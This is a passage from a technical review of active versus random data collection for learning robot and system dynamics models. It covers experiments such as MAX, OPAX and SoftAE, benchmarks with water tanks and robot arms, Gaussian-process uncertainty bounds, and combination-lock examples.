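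The maze experiments help separate the effect of planning from the effect of the information reward. The baseline is soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm that keeps some randomness in its actions, so these results don't show how purely random data would do. Planning with a learned model but no information reward improved only slightly on the baseline. With the information reward added, the agent generally reached the goal in far fewer steps. The advantage was small in an open maze and much larger in mazes with walls.

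Shyam and colleagues' older experiments with MAX also compare it mainly with agents that already seek novelty. One test uses a 50-state chain in which the left and right actions are swapped in about half the states, so always choosing "right" fails. MAX was at least ten times as efficient as two reactive learners, one that received bonuses for novelty and one that acted on sampled value estimates. A random walk would reach the far end in fewer than one episode in ten billion, because it would need a net gain of 48 states in a 59-step episode.

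In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot controlled by MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps. The reactive agents got about halfway in the same time. On Half Cheetah, another simulated robot, data from MAX also led to better task performance than data from the reactive agents. The results from Shyam and colleagues are strong evidence that planning beats reacting on coverage and task performance, but they don't include a speed-up over random data or a comparison of how fast uncertainty falls.

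### Prediction error on soft robots

Soft robots bend along their whole bodies, so their dynamics are hard to derive from physics. In *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) applied OPAX's optimistic planner to several soft robots in a method they called SoftAE. Its reward is the ensemble's standard deviation, without OPAX's logarithm. They compared SoftAE with random actions and H-UCRL, and measured the model's error directly for one simulated arm.

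Twelve torques control the arm, and its state has 58 numbers. For the test, the researchers recorded movements towards 500 targets spread evenly across the workspace. They cut each recording when the arm reached its target, so that resting near a target would not dominate the data. This left 17,451 transitions. They scaled every component of the state by its standard deviation and computed the mean squared error of the predicted next state.

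SoftAE's squared error was about 4.6 times lower than random collection's and 14 times lower than H-UCRL's. Its typical error, without squaring, was about 2.1 times smaller than with random data. H-UCRL, which pursued a single reward, ended up with about three times the squared error of random collection.

If squared error fell in proportion to the amount of data, random collection could close the gap with 4.6 times as many episodes. The researchers ran a similar comparison, with 500 episodes for random collection and 100 for SoftAE, although they measured task returns instead of error. Both models were used to plan movements to a near target and a far one. Random collection overtook SoftAE's 100-episode result on the near target, where the arm barely had to move from rest, but levelled off well below it on the far target.

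The random policy draws new torques at every control step, a hundred times a second. Zheng and colleagues explain that these torques tend to cancel, and that the arm springs back towards its rest position before it travels far. Maps of where the tip went show random data crowded around the rest position, while SoftAE's data spread much more evenly. A policy that held each random torque for longer would probably push the arm further, so the 4.6-fold gap applies to this kind of random collection.

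On a simulated fish and a simulated leg with artificial muscles, the researchers measured only task returns. With models trained on random data, the fish failed to swim to a target or away from one, and the leg failed to hop in either direction. All four tasks need coordinated movements that random actions rarely produce.

In another test, the arm had to reach past rigid obstacles, either beneath a bar or through a gap at the base of a wall. Random collection recorded contacts with the exposed surfaces but didn't find the movements that would take the arm around the obstacles. Only SoftAE succeeded consistently at both tasks.

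On the simulated arm, the mean, sampling and optimistic planners performed similarly, much as they had on the pendulum. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for large torques from the exploration reward and ran each method with 20 seeds. Under moderate penalties, the optimistic planner performed as well as before, while the mean and sampling planners got much worse. Under the largest penalty, some optimistic runs also ended up making only small, uninformative movements. Optimism appears to matter most when reaching informative data is penalized.

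The hardware test used a silicone arm driven by air pressure in six chambers. Its state has 32 numbers, and the researchers ran each method three times. All three methods did about equally well on a near target, and SoftAE did best on a far one. Over 20 random targets, SoftAE's tip error averaged 2 mm and reached 4.70 mm at worst, while H-UCRL's worst was 49.41 mm. Random collection did reasonably well on the close targets but was less consistent overall. A run of 100 episodes took about 6.5 hours on this arm, so collecting five times as much random data would take more than a day.

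Zheng and colleagues do not report how fast the ensemble's uncertainty fell. Their error measurements are more relevant in practice than the pendulum curves, but they can't be converted into that rate.

### Benchmarks where random inputs nearly tie

*Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification* (Xie and Bemporad, 2025) reports much smaller gains. It simulates a pair of connected water tanks, a chemical plant that oxidizes ethylene, and an industrial robot arm. The learner observes only the input it applies and one noisy output, such as the water level in the lower tank. At every time step, it picks the next input from a fixed list by looking one step ahead.

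Their main method, ideal, scores each possible input by an estimate of the prediction's variance plus a bonus for being far from earlier data. They tested it with a feedforward network, which predicts from the last few inputs and outputs, and with a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state. They averaged the results over 30 runs for the feedforward network and 10 for the recurrent one. The table gives R² on test data, the percentage of the output's variation that the predictions account for.

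| System | Network | Random inputs | Ideal | Ideal, with limits on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | Feedforward | 97.92 | 98.17 | 97.08 |
| Water tanks | Recurrent | 96.67 | 97.24 | 96.08 |
| Ethylene plant | Feedforward | 92.57 | 92.96 | 92.56 |
| Ethylene plant | Recurrent | 92.22 | 92.78 | 92.66 |
| Robot arm | Feedforward | 98.16 | 98.62 | 97.54 |
| Robot arm | Recurrent | 92.04 | 95.79 | 92.65 |

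Without limits on the output, the active method beat random inputs in all six cases, mostly by less than one percentage point. The variation that the predictions leave unexplained is a better measure of the gap. With random inputs, it was 1.06 to 1.33 times as large as with the active method in five cases, and 1.9 times as large for the recurrent model of the robot arm. For the soft arm, it was 4.6 times as large.

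Two features of the tests make the gap look smaller. First, the outputs contain measurement noise, with a standard deviation of 2% of the output for the tanks and 8% for the other two systems. No model can predict this noise, so it adds to every method's unexplained variation and pulls the ratios towards one. Second, the test data for the tanks come from random inputs drawn from the same list, so the test mostly measures accuracy in the conditions that random collection visits, where it should do best. The soft arm's test used purposeful movements across the whole workspace.

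The last column shows results when the active method was penalized for pushing the output outside set limits. It did worse than random inputs in three of the six cases and tied in a fourth. The comparison is uneven because the random inputs were chosen without regard to the limits. On the robot arm, random collection exceeded the limits by about four times as much on average as the feedforward version of ideal did. Protecting the equipment during data collection reduces the benefit of active exploration, which was already small on these systems.

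Some active methods did worse than random inputs even without limits. One of them, iGS, chooses inputs that are far from earlier inputs and should also produce outputs far from earlier outputs. On the robot arm it scored 94.74 with the feedforward network, against 98.16 for random inputs, and 89.06 against 92.04 with the recurrent one. Without a penalty, the feedforward version of iGS exceeded the researchers' output limits of ±0.4 by 0.27 on average, while random inputs exceeded them by 0.01. iGS probably collected much of its data at extremes that hardly matter for the test.

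Xie and Bemporad also tried query by committee, the closest of their methods to ensemble disagreement, which picks the input on which several models disagree most. They left it out of the reported results because it performed poorly even compared with random inputs. At each step, their version updates all but one of the models on the new observation. The models therefore share nearly all their data, so their disagreement may be a poor measure of their uncertainty. Like the other methods in these benchmarks, it also planned only one step ahead, so its failure is weak evidence against planners that use disagreement over a longer horizon.

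## How fast can the uncertainty fall in theory?

The experiments compare strategies, but none gives a rate at which uncertainty falls as data accumulate. Theory gives a rate for Gaussian processes. In the simplest case, the learner can measure at any state and action, which most physical systems don't allow. The guarantee is weaker when the learner must collect data along trajectories and doesn't know the dynamics.

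### A learner that can measure anywhere

Suppose the learner always measures at the input where the model's variance is largest. Each measurement then yields as much information as any single measurement could. The total information from N observations also has a ceiling, the maximum information gain:

γ_N = max over z₁, …, z_N of ½ ln det(I + K_N/σ²)

The maximum information gain is the most that any N observations could reveal about f under the chosen kernel. It depends on the kernel, the noise and the set of allowed inputs, but not on the values the learner observes.

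Let Vₙ be the largest variance anywhere after n observations. Observation n takes place at the most uncertain input, so it yields ½ ln(1 + Vₙ₋₁/σ²) nats. With a fixed kernel, new data never raise the variance at any input, so V never goes up, and each of the N gains is at least ½ ln(1 + V_N/σ²). The gains sum to at most γ_N, so

½ ln(1 + V_N/σ²) ≤ γ_N/N

Solving for the variance gives

V_N ≤ σ² (exp(2γ_N/N) − 1)

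which is close to 2σ²γ_N/N once γ_N/N is small. The variance can stay high only while the learner keeps receiving large amounts of information, and there are only γ_N nats to receive.

A linear model makes this concrete. Let f(z) be a weighted sum of four features of z. The four weights are unknown, each with prior variance 1, the feature vector has length at most one, and the noise variance is 0.1. The determinant in γ_N then reduces to that of a 4 × 4 matrix, I + A/σ², where A sums the outer products of the N feature vectors with themselves. The trace of A is at most N because no feature vector is longer than one. For a given trace, the determinant is largest when all four eigenvalues are equal, at N/4 each. So

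γ_N ≤ ½ · 4 · ln(1 + N/(4 × 0.1)) = 2 ln(1 + 2.5N)

| Observations | Ceiling on information (nats) | Bound on the largest variance | Largest variance with four perpendicular feature directions, measured equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 | 0.025 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000 | 15.6 | 0.0032 | 0.00040 |
| 10,000 | 20.3 | 0.00041 | 0.00004 |

Ten times as much data adds only 4.6 nats to the ceiling on total information, so the bound falls almost in proportion to 1/N. The last column shows what the learner would achieve if the features could point in any direction. The bound is six to ten times too high because it spreads the total evenly over all observations, although most of the information comes from the first few.

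### What OPAX guarantees

A learner that has to run policies can't go straight to the most uncertain input. Sukhija and colleagues prove two theorems for this case. The second covers Gaussian processes. It assumes Gaussian noise and a fixed true f whose kernel norm, a measure of the function's size and roughness, is at most a constant B. With probability at least 1 − δ, after N episodes of OPAX,

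max over π of E[ max over z in τ of ½ Σⱼ vⱼ(z) ] ≤ C · β_N · T^(3/2) · √(γ_N/N)

Here C is a constant that doesn't depend on N or T, and γ_N measures the information from N whole episodes of T steps each. The left side is the largest variance a policy encounters in one episode, averaged over the noise, for the policy with the highest such average. The bound therefore holds for every policy.

An average over episodes can be small even when the model is still very uncertain about a rarely visited region. If no policy reaches some region more than once in a hundred episodes, a variance of 1 there adds at most 0.005 per state component to the left side. Sukhija and colleagues also prove that the variance at every reachable input goes to zero with probability one if γ_N grows no faster than a power of ln N, but they give no rate. Their written proof has a small gap because it treats the sum of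 a sequence of failure probabilities as finite when the sequence tends to zero, which isn't true of 1/n, for example. Choosing 1/n² repairs the step and increases β only slightly.

The first theorem covers any calibrated Bayesian model. It bounds the information that the best policy could expect to gain in episode N, averaged over the data so far, by

C · β_N · T^(3/2) · √(M_N/N)

where M_N is a complexity measure due to Curi and colleagues. To compute it, add up the variances at every visited input over N episodes, using the model from before each episode, and take the largest total that any data could produce. If M_N grows more slowly than N, the available information goes to zero. Sukhija and colleagues call worst-case bounds on M_N an open research problem in general, so the theorem gives no explicit rate for neural ensembles.

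### How the proof works

The proof follows the same averaging idea as the free-query argument, with two extra steps in the middle to handle planning.

1. More data never raise the variance, so the score of the best exploration policy at the end is at most that policy's average score against the models from all earlier episodes. Against each earlier model, the best policy for that model would have scored at least as well.
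2. The learner runs the optimistic policy instead. Its predicted score is at least as high as the best real score, so the shortfall is at most the gap between its predicted and real scores.
3. Given the earlier limit on the planning error at each step, (1 + √d) β ‖s‖, this gap is at most a constant times T β, multiplied by the sum of the standard deviations along the episode.
4. The proof has now reached a sum of standard deviations, but the information ceiling limits a sum of variances. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of NT numbers is at most √(NT) times the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by N gives β T^(3/2) √(M_N/N).

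For Gaussian processes, another lemma from Curi and colleagues replaces M_N with γ_N.

### What trajectories and unknown dynamics cost

The free-query bound on the variance is proportional to γ_N/N, while OPAX's is proportional to √(γ_N/N). The square root comes from planning errors, which scale with the standard deviation. When the variance is small, the standard deviation is much larger. For example, a variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1. If γ_N and β_N stayed constant, halving the free-query bound would take twice as much data, while halving OPAX's would take four times as many episodes.

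The horizon factor, T^(3/2), includes a factor of T because an error at one step can affect the score of every later step. The remaining √T comes from Cauchy–Schwarz. In the pendulum experiments with Gaussian processes, T was 100, so the horizon factor is 1,000, and √N cancels it only after a million episodes. The bound loosens as episodes get longer, even though longer episodes collect more data. The theorem guarantees convergence but gives no usable estimate of how many episodes a pendulum needs.

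The confidence width β_N also makes the bound fall more slowly. The confidence band must contain f at every input and after every episode simultaneously, which for Gaussian processes makes β_N grow like √γ_N. The whole bound is then proportional to γ_N/√N. In the four-feature example with 100-step episodes, going from 100 to 1,000 episodes lowers γ_N/√N by a factor of about 2.6, compared with 7.8 for the free-query bound over the same tenfold increase in data.

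OPAX's bound may be larger than necessary partly because of how it is proved. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that draws one plausible model per episode and follows the best policy for it. The paper bounds the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Summed over N episodes, OPAX's bound has the form γ T √(NT), the same as an older regret bound by Kakade and colleagues for an optimistic agent. The newer bound is √γ T √(NT), apart from logarithms and the number of inputs, so it is smaller by a factor of √γ. It also uses the information the agent is expected to collect, which is never more than the maximum. But the newer bound is an average over functions drawn from the Gaussian process, and it concerns task rewards. It is still a guess that exploring for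 information could give the same improvement.

The theorem also relies heavily on Gaussian noise. If the means of the imagined and real next states are close together compared with the spread of the noise, the two distributions overlap almost completely. The agent then usually ends up in a state that both would have produced, so the error has little chance to grow. The bound gets worse as the noise gets smaller, because the same error in the mean leaves less overlap.

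Sukhija and colleagues also prove a version for sub-Gaussian noise, which has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and includes bounded noise and no noise at all. The proof can't use the overlap argument, so it assumes that f and the uncertainty estimate change at a limited rate, and compares two trajectories that start from slightly different states. Even in a linear system, the distance between them can grow exponentially with episode length. The bound then contains β_N^T in place of β_N. With β = 2 and T = 100, that factor is about 10³⁰. Only this version could apply to the noiseless robot arm with four blocks.

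### How much there is to learn

Both the free-query bound and OPAX's bound depend on how fast γ grows with the number of observations n. Sukhija and colleagues list published growth rates for three common kernels. The linear kernel describes linear functions, and the squared exponential kernel, also known as RBF, describes very smooth ones. The Matérn kernel has a parameter ν that controls smoothness, and small values allow rougher functions. In the table, D is the total number of state and action inputs, and the last column ignores logarithms for the Matérn kernel.

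| Kernel | Growth of γₙ, at most | Free-query variance for the pendulum (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | D ln n | (ln n)/n |
| Squared exponential | (ln n)^(D+1) | (ln n)⁴/n |
| Matérn | n^(D/(2ν+D)) × (ln n)^(2ν/(2ν+D)) | n^(−0.625) for ν = 5/2 |

A high power of ln n falls below n only when n is very large. Ignoring constants, (ln n)⁴ drops below n at about 5,500 observations, so the bound becomes useful for the pendulum at a realistic amount of data. For the robot arm with four blocks, D is 62, and the bound on γₙ, (ln n)⁶³, stays above n until n reaches about 10¹⁶². The squared exponential kernel still satisfies the theorem's conditions for the arm, but the rate is of no practical use there.

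OPAX's bound falls even more slowly for rougher functions. It is proportional to γ_N/√N, so it goes to zero only if γ_N grows more slowly than √N. For a Matérn kernel with D inputs, that requires ν > D/2, so the common choice ν = 5/2 works for at most four inputs. The pendulum has three, and its bound falls like N^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many episodes. The robot arm would need ν above 31, and functions that smooth could hardly describe contact between a gripper and a block.

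These growth rates also assume that the inputs stay in a bounded region, but Gaussian noise can in principle push a state anywhere. Flynn and colleagues point out that the maximum information gain on an unbounded domain usually grows linearly with N. For the squared exponential and Matérn kernels with prior variance 1, it becomes (N/2) ln(1 + 1/σ²), the information gained from N inputs too far apart to inform one another. The averaging argument then gives only V_N ≤ 1, which is the prior variance.

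Flynn and colleagues solve this by bounding how far from the origin an agent's states are likely to get. Suppose f is a draw from a Gaussian process and the current state lies within some ball. The function's largest value over a ball grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the radius, so the next state probably lies in a slightly larger ball. Repeating this argument at each step, they prove that over M steps, with probability at least 1 − 2/M, every state stays within a radius that grows like √(ln M), whatever the exploration strategy. The constants are large, so this preserves the growth rate but does little to improve the actual numbers. For three inputs, a length-scale of 1 and 10,000 steps, their formula gives a radius of about 990.

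Unbounded states are less of a problem for OPAX's second theorem, which assumes a fixed f with kernel norm at most B. If the prior variance is 1 everywhere, |f| never exceeds B, so only noise can carry a state far away, and the rates for bounded regions should hold up to logarithmic factors. The linear kernel is an exception because its prior variance grows with distance from the origin. Flynn and colleagues expect such kernels to need policies that keep the system stable.

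They also tested how well the kernel predicts the speed of learning, using a simulated navigation task with two state and two action variables. The agent ran 100 episodes of 20 steps with each of four kernels, and the results were averaged over 20 random seeds. In theory, total regret should grow like the number of steps to the power 0.5 for the squared exponential kernel, and 0.72, 0.79 and 0.90 for Matérn kernels with ν of 5/2, 3/2 and 1/2. The measured curves followed these rates quite closely. This supports the theory's account of smoothness, at least for four inputs and functions that come from the assumed kernel.

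### Does choosing the points improve the rate?

Caron and colleagues derive a rate without assuming any exploration strategy. They use a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel and a function f of smoothness α, which is roughly the number of derivatives that f has. The distribution over plausible functions then contracts around the true f at the rate

n^(−1/(2 + D/α))

and they conclude that the information gain from a new transition goes to zero at the same rate. For three inputs and α = 5/2, this is n^(−0.31).

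The rate describes the typical error, so the variance v falls at its square, n^(−0.625), which matches the free-query entry for the Matérn kernel in the table above. When v is small, one more observation yields about v/(2σ²) nats, so under free sampling the information gain should fall at the squared rate too. The published rate is therefore slower than a Gaussian process should achieve. Halving the gain takes about nine times as much data at n^(−0.31) and three times as much at n^(−0.625).

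Caron and colleagues describe their rate as one for passive or random sampling and suggest that active sampling can beat it under certain conditions. *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning*, a paper they cite by Castro, Willett and Nowak, shows that it can't under Caron and colleagues' own smoothness assumption. Castro, Willett and Nowak consider a learner that can measure a function anywhere in a D-dimensional unit cube, with Gaussian noise. They call a strategy active if each location may depend on earlier measurements, and passive otherwise. For functions of smoothness α, they prove that no strategy of either kind can guarantee an average squared error that falls faster than n^(−2α/(2α+D)), a rate that passive methods achieve. For the pendulum's three inputs and α = 5/2, this rate is again n^(−0.625).

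If the dynamics are known only to be smooth, active exploration can't improve the exponent in the rate at which uncertainty falls, because small details could be anywhere in the input space. If that space is divided into small cells, each cell may or may not contain a small bump. Detecting a bump of height h takes about σ²/h² measurements in its cell, where σ² is the noise variance, and finding it reveals nothing about the other cells. An active learner must therefore take about that many measurements in every cell, as an even grid would, though it may still save a constant factor.

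Choosing measurements actively improves the exponent when the function is hard to learn only in a small part of the space. Castro and colleagues study functions that are constant except for jumps along a boundary. A passive learner takes most of its measurements in flat regions, where a few would be enough, and its squared error falls no faster than n^(−1/D). An active learner's error can fall no faster than n^(−1/(D−1)), as if the space had one dimension fewer.

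Their algorithm gets part of the way there in two stages. It spends half the measurements evenly over the whole space to make a rough map, and the other half in the cells where the map shows a boundary. The first stage has to find the whole boundary, because the second stage never returns to a part that it missed. A boundary that happens to line up with the grid is easy to miss, so the algorithm draws D + 1 maps on shifted grids. Apart from logarithms, the amount of data must grow by these factors to cut the squared error tenfold:

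| Inputs | Passive sampling | Two-stage algorithm | Limit for active sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 215 | 100 |

Robots that make contact with objects have dynamics somewhat like this, so a learner could gain a lot by concentrating on the moment of contact.

A learner that uses a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel can't exploit this if it just measures where the variance is largest. The variance doesn't depend on the observed outputs, so the learner could choose all its inputs before taking any measurements. By Castro and colleagues' definition, that is passive sampling. Ensemble disagreement does depend on the outputs and could, in principle, draw the learner towards a boundary. OPAX's policies also depend on the outputs, even with a fixed kernel, because the agent needs the mean prediction to plan how to reach an uncertain place.

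Measuring at random inputs does almost as well as always measuring at the most uncertain input, which the averaging argument suggests is a good strategy. In *Random Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*, Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2023) draw n inputs independently from a fixed distribution over a closed, bounded region. They bound the largest variance anywhere in the region, which is harder to control than the average. They prove that, with high probability, this variance is at most a constant times σ²γₙ/n once n is large enough. The bound has the same order as for a learner that always picks the most uncertain input, and it matches known lower bounds up to logarithms.

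A random learner's measurements reflect the average variance, so the proof must show that the maximum variance can't be much higher than the average. A kernel can be written as a weighted sum of basic functions called eigenfunctions. Salgia and colleagues assume that the weights shrink fast enough and that no eigenfunction exceeds some constant F in absolute value, which prevents any point from staying much more uncertain than the rest. With enough random inputs, the variance at every point is close to what the sampling distribution alone would predict, and the information in the random data is at least a fixed fraction of n/σ² times the largest variance. That information can't exceed γₙ, which gives the bound on the largest variance.

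For random inputs, the constants in the lemmas give an upper bound of about 8.3 F² σ²γₙ/n on the largest variance. Always sampling the most uncertain input gives a bound of about 2σ²γₙ/n. Since F is at least 1 when the sampling distribution has total probability one, the bound for random inputs is at least four times larger, although the true variances may be closer. Without noise, the largest variance falls much faster under both strategies. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and three input dimensions, it falls like n^(−5/3), up to logarithmic factors.

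Salgia and colleagues also tested random inputs on a practical problem, finding the maximum of a function of two, four or six variables. Their algorithm samples at random and repeatedly discards regions that can't contain the maximum. Across 1,000 measurements and ten runs, its regret was comparable to that of two algorithms that choose their inputs more carefully. On the six-variable function, the random algorithm took 1.2 seconds and the slower of the other two took 120, because the random algorithm doesn't have to search for the best input to measure.

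The theorem holds for any sampling distribution that gives every part of the region some probability, but the constants depend on that distribution. If a tenth of the region receives only one measurement in a thousand, uncertainty there falls roughly as though the learner had a hundred times less data than with even sampling. The exponent doesn't change, but the learner might never collect enough data to benefit from it. When an agent acts at random on a physical system, the dynamics determine the sampling distribution and may give some reachable states almost no probability.

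The theory doesn't yet prove that active exploration is faster than random collection. Sukhija and colleagues prove an upper bound on uncertainty for OPAX but no lower bound for random collection, so random collection could do equally well or better. Under free sampling with a smooth kernel, the results of Salgia and colleagues show that uncertainty falls with the same exponent under both methods. A proof that active exploration has a large advantage would have to use the fact that the learner must steer the system to the places it wants to measure, which free sampling leaves out.

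## When does random data collection fall far behind?

When random actions almost never lead to some reachable states, the model's uncertainty about those states stays at its starting value, however much data the learner collects elsewhere.

### A region that random actions seldom enter

Suppose one small region of a pendulum's states lies more than three length-scales from every other state the pendulum visits, so measurements elsewhere barely reduce the variance there. If we treat the region as a single input, with the same prior variance of 1 and noise variance of 0.1 as before, its variance after n visits is 1/(1 + 10n). Random actions enter the region with probability 0.001 per step, while a planner reaches it every ten steps.

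After 1,000 steps, the planner has made 100 visits and the variance is 0.001. Random collection has made one visit on average. One visit leaves a variance of 0.091, but the average variance over all runs is 0.41, because about 37% of runs have no visits and their variance is still 1.

| Steps | Variance with random actions, averaged over runs | Variance with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.0099 |
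| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.00010 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00001 |

Once both have made many visits, the random agent needs a constant 100 times as much data as the planner to reach the same uncertainty, because the planner visits 100 times as often. This ratio can be arbitrarily large. Uncertainty does not fall until the first visit, and the random agent in Caron and colleagues' Mountain Car experiment had still not reached the top of the hill after 10,000 steps.

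### A boundary that random inputs seldom cross

Mania, Jordan and Recht (2020), in *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees*, give an example where the ratio grows exponentially with the size of the system. The state x and the input u each have d components, and the input has length at most 1. The system starts at zero and has no noise:

x′ = ½x + u  if ‖x‖ ≤ 3/2

x′ = A₂x + u  if ‖x‖ > 3/2

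The learner knows where the boundary lies but not the matrix A₂. No transition that starts inside the boundary depends on A₂, so the uncertainty about A₂ does not change until the state crosses the boundary.

Mania and colleagues say only that random inputs take a long time to cross the threshold in high dimensions, because the chance that independent inputs line up is exponentially small in d. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from the paper. If every input is a random direction of length 1, each step quarters the squared length of the state and adds 1 on average, so the squared length settles around 4/3. The next squared length is then 4/3 + 1.155 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the state and the new input. It exceeds 9/4 only if cos θ is above 0.79.

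| Dimension d | Chance that a random input lines up closely enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0018 |
| 30 | 0.00000005 |

The last two figures underestimate how often the state crosses, because some states are longer than typical and need less alignment. Averaging over the spread of lengths, with a normal approximation for the squared length, gives a chance of crossing of about 0.008 per step in ten dimensions and 0.000015 in thirty. Each extra dimension still cuts the chance by roughly a quarter, and in thirty dimensions the first crossing takes about 70,000 steps.

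A constant input of length 1 takes the state to lengths 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The state crosses the threshold on the third step, so the fourth transition is the first to give information about A₂. Learning all of A₂ in thirty dimensions takes such transitions in thirty independent directions, or about 120 steps if each run starts from zero.

The example depends on drawing a fresh input at every step. A learner that picked a random direction and held it for three steps would always cross the boundary, without a model or planning. The same caution applies to the random torques on the soft arm. These comparisons show how badly independent random actions can do, but not that every kind of random data collection does badly.

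### Planning towards the least-measured direction

The method of Mania and colleagues applies to systems of the form

x′ = A φ(x, u) + w

where φ is a known list of k features, A is an unknown matrix and w is noise. A pendulum fits if the features are its angular velocity, the sine of its angle and the torque. Only three numbers are then unknown, and data from the bottom of the swing also pin down the behavior at the top. An unvisited region stays uncertain only if the model treats it as separate from the regions with data, as a kernel with a short length-scale does.

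The learner keeps a k × k matrix G, the sum of φφᵀ over all transitions so far. For a given feature vector, the quantity φᵀG⁻¹φ plays the part of the Gaussian process variance: it is large where the data say little. The learner repeats three steps:

1. It finds the direction in feature space that the data cover least, which is the eigenvector of G with the smallest eigenvalue. Using its current estimate of A, it plans at most H inputs that should end in a feature vector with a large component in that direction, or in one where φᵀG⁻¹φ exceeds a threshold.
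2. It follows the plan with feedback. At each step it picks the input that should bring the next state closest to the planned one. If some available input would give a very uncertain feature vector right away, it applies that input and drops the plan.
3. It fits A again by least squares to all the data.

The theorem requires the features to be bounded and to change at a limited rate, so a small disturbance to the state can't change them abruptly. From any state and for any direction, some sequence of at most H inputs must produce a feature vector with a component of at least α in that direction. At each step, some input must keep the distance to the planned state to at most γ times its previous value, apart from noise. The noise must be below a limit that shrinks as 1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1) grows. For a pendulum with a time step of 0.05, γ is at least 1.05, so this sum is at least about 33 for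 a 20-step plan. The learner also needs enough initial data for a rough estimate of A and a way to solve the planning problem, which is intractable in general.

With high probability, the error in A after T steps is then at most, apart from logarithms,

C · (b/α) · √( (d + k) / (T/H − N₀) )

where C is a constant, b bounds the size of the noise and N₀ allows for plans that the learner cut short. N₀ grows only like a power of ln T. The division by H appears because the proof guarantees just one useful measurement per plan. Otherwise this is the standard rate for linear regression: the error falls as 1/√T, so the squared error falls as 1/T. OPAX's bound on the variance falls more slowly, but it doesn't require the right features in advance.

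The theorem requires initial data that already cover every feature direction, including those that only become active beyond the boundary. In the example above, collecting such data is the whole difficulty. The theorem describes how fast a learner can refine its estimate of a region it has already visited, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will find that region in the first place. Mania and colleagues also note that without noise the initial data determine A exactly, which makes their result trivial in that case.

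The theorem doesn't cover the example, because the features jump at the boundary. In the smoothed version that satisfies the conditions, the dynamics change gradually as one state component changes sign, and the inputs have to be large. Random inputs that large would probably drive the state to both sides of the boundary often. The paper therefore proves that active learning works in one kind of system and shows that independent random inputs fail in another.

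### Combination locks

In a system with finitely many states, the usual dynamics model is a table with separate next-state probabilities for each state-action pair. Data about one pair carry no information about any other, so uncertainty about a pair can't fall until the learner tries that action in that state.

The standard hard case is the combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a simple version, a row of states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent to the next state and the other ends the episode. Which action is correct varies from state to state. With random actions, half of the remaining episodes end at each state:

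| Correct actions needed to reach the state | Expected visits in 10,000 random episodes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 313 |
| 10 | 9.8 |
| 15 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.0095 |

Random data collection takes about a million episodes on average to reach the last of these states. A learner that uses its model can repeat the actions it knows are correct and try an untested action at the first unfamiliar state. If that action fails, the learner can infer the right one by elimination, so it needs at most 21 episodes. One policy reaches the last state every time, so the state is reachable in the strongest sense.

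An agent that follows a task reward may do no better than random. In the combination lock from *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, every path that misses the combination has zero reward. Q-learning estimates the long-term reward of each action, and its estimates start at zero and stay there until it finds the combination, so they can't guide its choices. A reward can also lead an agent away from the uncertain region. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests agents on two locks side by side, with final rewards of 0.25 and 1.0. An agent that settles for the easier 0.25 reward leaves the better lock unexplored.

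Locks are an extreme case because a single mistake ends the attempt. They prove that no general guarantee for random collection can avoid an exponential factor, but they don't show how closely a given robot resembles a lock.

### Exploring before the task is known

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) prove in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that deliberate exploration can avoid the exponential factor in every finite system. Their learner explores without any reward, then uses its data to plan for whatever reward function it is given later. The system has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps.

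The main difficulty is that some states may be nearly impossible to reach under any policy. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. They set δ = ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the loss of reward they will accept. Being wrong about a state at one step loses at most H in reward when the policy reaches it. There are SH combinations of state and step, so even a model that is completely wrong about all the insignificant ones loses at most SH · δ · H = ε/2 because of them.

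For each state and step, the algorithm defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It runs an existing learning algorithm on that reward to find policies that reach the state, then modifies them to act at random on arrival so that every action gets tried. It collects the final dataset by running policies drawn at random from the whole set. For every significant state and every action, the probability that an episode in this dataset includes that action in that state is at least 1/(2SAH) of the highest probability any policy could achieve.

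The lock with 20 correct actions has 22 states (including one for failed attempts), two actions and 21 steps, so 2SAH is 1,848. On average, the final dataset tries each action in the last state at least once every 1,848 episodes, whereas random collection does so once every 2.1 million.

That comparison leaves out the episodes needed to find the policies. The theorem allows S²AH⁴/δ episodes for each pair of state and step, up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Even with δ set to 1, this is about 190 million episodes per pair, far more than random collection needs to open this lock. The guarantee beats random collection only for much longer locks, because the number of episodes random collection needs grows exponentially with the lock's length, while the bound grows polynomially. The 21-episode strategy shows how loose the bound is on an easy case.

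Once ε is small, the total is about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, and Jin and colleagues prove that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε². With a single reward given in advance, S would replace S². The extra factor of S arises because a model good enough for every task requires estimating, for each state and action, the probabilities of up to S next states, not just the average reward that follows.

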